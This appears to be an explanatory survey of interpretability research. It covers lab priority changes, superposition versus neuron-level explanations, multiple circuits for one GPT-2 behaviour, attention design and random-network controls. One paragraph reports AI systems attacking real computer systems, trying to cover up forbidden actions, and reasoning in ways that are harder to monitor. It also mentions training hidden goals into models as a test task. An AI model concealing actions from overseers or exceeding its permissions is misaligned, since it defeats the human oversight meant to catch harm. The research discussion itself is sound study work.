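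Such citations are fairly common in the public text collections that the team used to examine features, so they are one place where the ability to add would lower the loss, even though the text contains no arithmetic problem. But the model may have learned the addition feature from other text. To find out whether citations helped produce it, researchers would have to remove or alter them and retrain the model. Lindsey and colleagues call the way training produces these circuits mysterious.

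### The laboratories change their priorities

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues write that they were disappointed with the progress of such work, their own and other people's. They now choose problems that could help make advanced AI safe, and measure their progress on concrete tasks.

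Several technical obstacles contributed to the decision. Sparse autoencoders and similar methods leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which hides what the disabled part did. The behaviours that matter most for safety now often involve long written reasoning, conversations and the use of outside tools, so an explanation of a single next token covers only a small part of them.

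The team's own work on sparse autoencoders was another reason. For much of 2024, the team judged autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a few active features, but couldn't say how much a gain in accuracy helped anyone understand the model. The team learned more by testing a specific prediction, that a classifier built on a few of these features would work better on unfamiliar data, which mostly proved false. The team still considers autoencoders useful for discovering unexpected concepts, but prefers to build a dedicated dataset when researchers already know which concept they want to study.

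They recommend testing methods on a "proxy task", a measurable problem in a current model that stands in for a larger goal. For instance, one group of researchers can train a hidden goal into a model and ask another group to find it. They advise trying simple methods first, such as prompting or probes, and developing complex ones only if those fail. One of their main examples is the evaluation experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where a direction from a single pair of prompts worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders.

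*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how they interact. Over the past year, it has moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying model cognition at other levels of detail.

Developers have more need to inspect a model's activations when they can learn less from what it writes. Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without doing so, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to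 know which concepts were active at the time and what led to the behaviour.

Some of the new work does concern training. Lindsey wants researchers to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour and anticipate how training will affect a model. He writes that alignment training, which is meant to shape a model's values and behaviour, "often generalizes poorly". To address these problems, researchers would need to explain how behaviour originates, but mainly behaviour that developers try to instil after pre-training. Explaining how concepts such as "opposite" or "Texas" originate is less urgent by this standard, since a developer can monitor or change a concept without knowing how it formed.

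### The case for continuing the ambitious programme

DeepMind's researchers call reverse-engineering models one bet among several and do not argue that everyone should stop. They accept that it might succeed with more time and investment, but want to judge it by its results on practical tasks. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, describes the change in stronger terms, writing that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field is "probably dead".

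Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the case for that vision in April 2025. He argued that researchers might come to understand the inner workings of AI systems before those systems become overwhelmingly powerful, and compared the goal to building a highly precise MRI scanner for models. A partial method can fail on behaviour that nobody thought to look for, so a method that revealed everything would be valuable even if it took longer to build.

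In the Alignment Forum discussion of the DeepMind post, one critic objected to choosing research by its expected payoff, arguing that scientific breakthroughs often come from open-ended curiosity and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. Another participant replied that most progress comes from incremental work, which can substantially reduce risk without a complete theory of intelligence. The examples of Newton and Darwin show that useful discoveries can be hard to foresee, but they don't show that complete reverse-engineering is likely to be one of those discoveries.

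Another criticism is that practical tests may select the wrong methods. According to *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, examining a model's internals takes extra work, but researchers judge methods that do this against simpler ones that don't. They then keep the methods that score well on the task, whether or not those methods help anyone understand the model. For example, subtracting the evaluation direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was useful even though the researchers had a very incomplete picture of what was happening inside the model.

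Understanding a mechanism can have practical uses its discoverers did not intend. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* points out that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. Some researchers are also more optimistic about the technical obstacles. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in even very large models are now understandable.

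Nanda, Engels and colleagues at DeepMind accept a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task when the aim is to understand something. Their approach therefore leaves room for research on how training produces concepts, if that research makes such predictions. For example, a team could predict how removing academic citations from the training text would affect a model's addition features, then train a small model to check. To learn whether the result holds for a model like Claude, someone with access to its training data would have to repeat at least part of the experiment at that scale.

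## Disagreement over a model's basic parts and over whether circuits are unique

To explain how training built a mechanism, researchers must first say what its parts are, and they disagree about this. Some describe a model using features that a second network has learned, while others use the model's own neurons. They also disagree over whether a behaviour has one circuit or many. Both disputes matter because researchers can trace how a part formed only if it belongs to the model and is not a product of their method.

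### The case for superposition

Interpretability researchers first treated neurons as a model's basic parts, but they have mostly given up on this approach. In Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, one neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things polysemantic, and language models appeared to contain many of them. For *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a team at Anthropic rated the neurons of a one-layer model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

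Superposition would explain such neurons. Suppose a network has to store three features in only two numbers. It can give the features directions 120 degrees apart. When only feature A is active, with strength 1, reading along A's direction gives 1 and reading along B's or C's gives cos 120° = −0.5. A nonlinear function that turns negative values into zero removes the two false readings. When A and B are both active with strength 1, both of their readings fall to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is wrong. But if each feature is active 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, A's reading is wrong in only about 2 per cent of the cases where A is active.

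Pythia-1B's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, and two random directions in it typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.02. The stream could therefore hold far more than 2,048 features with little interference between any two. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed that small artificial networks overlap features in this way, and suggested that real networks may do the same. If they do, the features a neuron responds to may have nothing in common except that they rarely interfere with each other, and researchers need a tool such as a sparse autoencoder to separate them.

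Comparisons between networks give some further support. Two networks could represent the same features but mix them into neurons differently, so comparing neurons would understate their similarity. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2026), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, found that measured similarity between toy models typically rose when they replaced neurons with sparse autoencoder features. They saw similar increases between image networks, and between image networks and brains.

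A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, however. If two features lie in perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the axes of the same two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though there are enough dimensions to represent the features separately. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three alternative explanations for polysemantic neurons.

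Learned features also lose information. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing the residual stream at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction usually makes a model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. An explanation in terms of those features leaves out whatever accounted for the difference.

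### Neurons that grow during training

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, co-wrote some of the early work on superposition. In October 2026 he argued that he and others had misread the evidence. He retrained Inception v1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100 per cent. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. Superposition would suggest that the smaller networks would instead combine unrelated things in the same neuron.

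Cammarata's main evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters. In most current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of which first passes through a nonlinear function, so the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Each sign is a "pole", and the two poles can have different jobs. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

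These figures depend on the rater's judgement. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a rater could count that as one job or several. The result also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the rater ignores it. Cammarata says a single score matters little and he included one because early reviewers wanted a rough number. He calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

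Cammarata's account of why one neuron does several jobs also describes how the neuron acquires them. He describes a neuron that detected the letters "iy", then grew during training to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization, compares it to a branch that sprouts smaller branches, and says he has seen it everywhere he has looked. Next-token training could plausibly produce such growth. The words that follow "diy" in a text are much like those that follow "do it yourself", so a neuron that already improves predictions after one phrase would need only a new input to improve them after the other.

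Training checkpoints could help show whether a neuron's several functions come from superposition or growth. If a neuron has several functions only because they rarely interfere with each other, a second function could appear with no link to the first, and training from a different random initialization should often pair different functions. If the functions grew out of one another, earlier checkpoints should contain the intermediate steps. Growth can happen, since one neuron grew from "iy" to "do it yourself". To estimate how common it is, researchers could choose polysemantic neurons at random in a finished Pythia model and check how many show such intermediate steps in earlier checkpoints.

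Cammarata attributes the cat-and-car neuron to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review* that includes several replies to his essay. The essay drew both praise and scepticism. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

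Hilton's and Cammarata's figures do not directly contradict each other, because a researcher might be able to label nine in ten neurons and still be unable to explain how thousands of them together produce an answer.

### Testing neurons by their effects

Two papers in November 2026 tested neurons more systematically. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a Goodfire paper that Cammarata co-wrote, studied the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer divides its neurons into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. For every token, the team set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen experts to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9 per cent, so most of the neurons' influence comes from the few that are strongly active.

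The team then traced which earlier parts of the model drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, and grouped these uses into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Using only the description, a judge model predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It also simulated the neuron's activity token by token. When the team removed a neuron, substituting the simulated activity repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The agents could also write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

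The 95 per cent figure comes from a comparison with random text, where even a vague description would often be enough. Passages on closely related subjects would be a harder test. The simulations are stronger evidence because they affect the model's predictions, but they cover only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what makes a neuron fire and used the Jacobian lens to describe in words what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raises the score of "John" in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs seem unrelated, and an earlier automated description of when it fires does not mention the name, but its output is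 the same in both.

In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Facts were more spread out, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

This standard is narrower than the original objection to neurons, which concerned unrelated inputs. The "John" neuron meets this standard because its output is one word, but a hacker's tool and an evangelist share only a name. An account of how the model came to represent either one would need to include the parts that distinguish them. The lens could also miss a second concept if there is no word for it.

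Neurons have a practical advantage for studying how concepts originate, because each neuron keeps its place in the network from one checkpoint to the next. Researchers can follow it without the matched dictionary that a crosscoder has to learn. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pre-training. But a neuron could still change its function during training, as completely as some attention heads in Pythia do when they stop copying names partway through.

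### More neurons per token in larger models

The most detailed sceptical reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested whether the Goodfire result holds across sizes, using 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers found the smallest number of neurons they could keep on each token without raising the loss by more than 2.9 per cent.

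In all four families of models without mixture-of-experts layers, the share of neurons needed for each token fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed rose about twentyfold, from 14,000 to 286,000. The number rose sixfold in Qwen3, 2.3-fold in OLMo and only 1.4-fold in Granite, whose models covered a smaller range of sizes.

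They also found that the Goodfire figure depends on what the test leaves out. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Goodfire left it untouched. Counting the shared expert raises the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule from 7.8 per cent to about 18 per cent. When the researchers ranked all the neurons together, keeping 12 per cent was enough.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the router depends much less on token identity.

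These measurements show how many neurons matter, not how easy each one is to understand. A model could use 286,000 neurons on a token, each with a clear function. Cammarata's 90 per cent estimate therefore still needs an independent test, which the same researchers plan to carry out. Their result, however, casts doubt on the hope that a researcher could explain a large model's answer by looking through its active neurons. It also means that even a complete history of how one neuron formed would account for only a tiny part of what the model does at one token.

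In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the Goodfire work but noted that interpretability was meant to explain and anticipate problematic behaviour in new situations. A description that fits a neuron on the ordinary text used to test it might fail in those situations.

Some researchers think that both sides are partly right. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress features in the residual stream but not in the neurons. One reason is that the stream needs compression much more. In Pythia-1B, 131,072 neurons across 16 layers write to the same 2,048 numbers, which is 64 neurons for each number. Another reason is that small overlaps between features add up to noise when many features are active, and if the neurons overlapped features as well, the errors would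 pass from layer to layer. On this view, it is reasonable to study the residual stream with a sparse autoencoder and the MLP layers with a catalogue of neurons.

OpenAI has tried to avoid the problem by changing how it trains models. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* starts from the view that most neurons in ordinary models do many jobs. The researchers train models in which each neuron has only a few dozen connections, and in these models they find small circuits that are sufficient for simple behaviours. But ordinary training may not produce the same circuits.

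### Two circuits for one sentence

Even if researchers agreed on the parts, they could still disagree about which parts carry out a behaviour. The standard test case is a circuit in GPT-2 small that Kevin Wang and colleagues described in 2022. Like the name-copying circuits that Tigges and colleagues traced in Pythia in 2024, it completes sentences like "When Mary and John left the office, John handed a key to" with the indirect object, "Mary". It has three main steps:

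- At the second "John", some attention heads detect that the name has already appeared.
- Inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where they make later heads pay less attention to "John".
- Name-mover heads at the end attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The circuit also has backup name-mover heads, which do little until researchers disable the main ones and then take over much of their work.

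The 2022 work treated this circuit as the part of the model responsible for the behaviour. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, tested whether it is the only one. They treated GPT-2 small as a network of about 32,500 connections, each carrying the output of one part to a later part. They used an optimisation method to find a small set of connections that could still do the task with all the others set to zero. They then ran it again with a penalty for choosing the same connections.

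| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections kept | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy using only these | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy using everything else | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two sets had only 96 connections in common, or 4.1 per cent of all those in either set. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Either set alone would have looked like the explanation by the usual criteria, since it can do the task and the model falls to guessing without it. As the team searched for 20 such sets, the number of connections common to all of them kept shrinking. A set of three connections could also do the task. None of the three is indispensable, because the method still found other good sets when any one of them was ruled out.

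Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that several mechanisms coexist during normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage. Their own figures complicate that reading. Set B can do the task alone, yet removing set A leaves the model doing no better than guessing, even though 1,193 of set B's 1,289 connections remain. The 96 connections that the two sets share may matter more than their number suggests, or the rest of the network may interfere with set B.

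The measure of success is also lenient, because it counts an answer as correct whenever "Mary" is more probable than "John", even if both are very unlikely. An optimiser with 32,500 switches may find many ways to pass this test, including some that the intact model never uses. A stricter test would check whether each set predicts how the intact model responds to altered sentences.

The team also offers a theoretical explanation. The number of possible sets of connections rises enormously as a network grows, and the researchers prove that superposition leads to many sets that do the same task with little overlap. The proof assumes superposition, which Cammarata disputes, at least for neurons, but the experiments do not depend on that assumption.

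If several circuits can account for one behaviour, knowing when one of them formed does not establish when the behaviour appeared. In GPT-2, for example, set A might become effective at a different point in training from set B. Similarly, the timing of the name-copying heads' appearance in Pythia is evidence that they matter, but other parts of the network may have been able to perform the same function.

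The problem is more serious for any theory in which training selects circuits. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) starts from the idea that circuits compete under gradient descent much as organisms do under natural selection, but concludes that defining a circuit is the harder problem. Gradient descent changes individual parameters, and the same parameters belong to many overlapping sets of connections.

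### Shared keys and more concentrated circuits

How widely a circuit spreads may depend on the model's design. In standard attention, each head computes its own queries, keys and values. Most leading models now save memory by using grouped query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared Pythia models, which use standard attention, with Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped query attention. Venkatesh disabled heads one after another, each time choosing the head whose loss most reduced performance on a task, until performance had fallen by 80 per cent.

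| Model | Indirect object | Repeated random tokens | Simple facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The numbers show how many attention heads were disabled. For every task, fewer heads had to be disabled in the Qwen model than in the Pythia model of similar size. Size made less difference, though the circuit for repeated tokens was slightly more spread out in the larger Pythia model. The most important heads in Pythia also changed between easier and harder facts, while those in Qwen stayed the same. Venkatesh concludes that large models with grouped attention may be easier to study than researchers usually assume.

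Part of the difference may arise because heads share keys and values. In Qwen2.5-7B, four sets serve 28 heads, so disabling one set affects seven heads. Another reason for caution is that in both Qwen models in the table, the most important head for indirect objects and for facts was in the first layer. A head there receives only the codes of individual tokens and their positions, so it cannot yet have information about who gave what to whom. Disabling it may disrupt an early step that nearly every task needs. As a control, Venkatesh disabled random heads in middle layers, which did no damage, but a better control would be to disable the first-layer head and test an unrelated task.

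Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training text, vocabulary and training method. To isolate the effect of attention, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in attention.

Such an experiment would matter for research on how circuits form during training, most of which relies on Pythia's checkpoints. Circuits formed at similar times in Pythia models of different sizes, but all those models use standard attention. If grouped attention changes where a circuit forms or how many heads it needs, Pythia's timelines might not apply to current models.

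### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The scanner measures many small regions, so a few will match the photographs by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has the same kind of problem.

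Researchers ran 300 film reviews through a version of BERT with random parameters, which had learned nothing. Several components of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. The correlations came from testing many components. With a significance threshold of 5 per cent, 600 independent tests would produce about 30 false positives. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests removes nearly all of them.

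The probe succeeds because a random network scrambles its input but does not erase it, so words such as "wonderful" still leave traces that a probe can use. Correcting for the number of tests would not help, because the information is really in the network, even though training did not put it there.

More elaborate methods can fail in the same way. Méloux and colleagues cite studies in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in untrained transformers, and others in which searches for circuits or high-level algorithms produced explanations of random networks. Interventions therefore rule out some of the errors that probes allow, but not all of them.

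As a basic control, they propose applying the whole method to a copy of the network with random parameters and reporting how much better it does on the trained one. When they did this for probes, some findings disappeared and many others became much smaller. Li and colleagues used the same kind of control when they probed an untrained transformer for Othello boards. Narrower controls include randomising a single block of layers to test whether that block contributes anything, and using a partly trained checkpoint to test whether a result depends on the later stages of training.

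A random control cannot settle which of two explanations of a trained network is right. Méloux and colleagues separate two causes of this problem, each with its own remedy. Probes and autoencoders may fit the same activations in many ways, and researchers can narrow the options by allowing only simpler explanations. In circuit searches, the network itself contains several pathways that are each sufficient for the behaviour, as with GPT-2's two sets of connections. Preferring simpler explanations does not help much in this case, and researchers need more varied interventions whose effects would differ depending on which explanation is right.

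The minimum control for a claim about a feature's origin is the network at step 0, because training cannot have produced anything a method finds there. Ge and colleagues' crosscoders on Pythia found features in the random starting network, many of which later faded. A checkpoint from just before a claimed change is a stricter control. If a method finds the plural feature equally well at step 500 and step 2,000, training between those steps cannot explain why the feature exists, even if the model learned to choose the right verb during that period.
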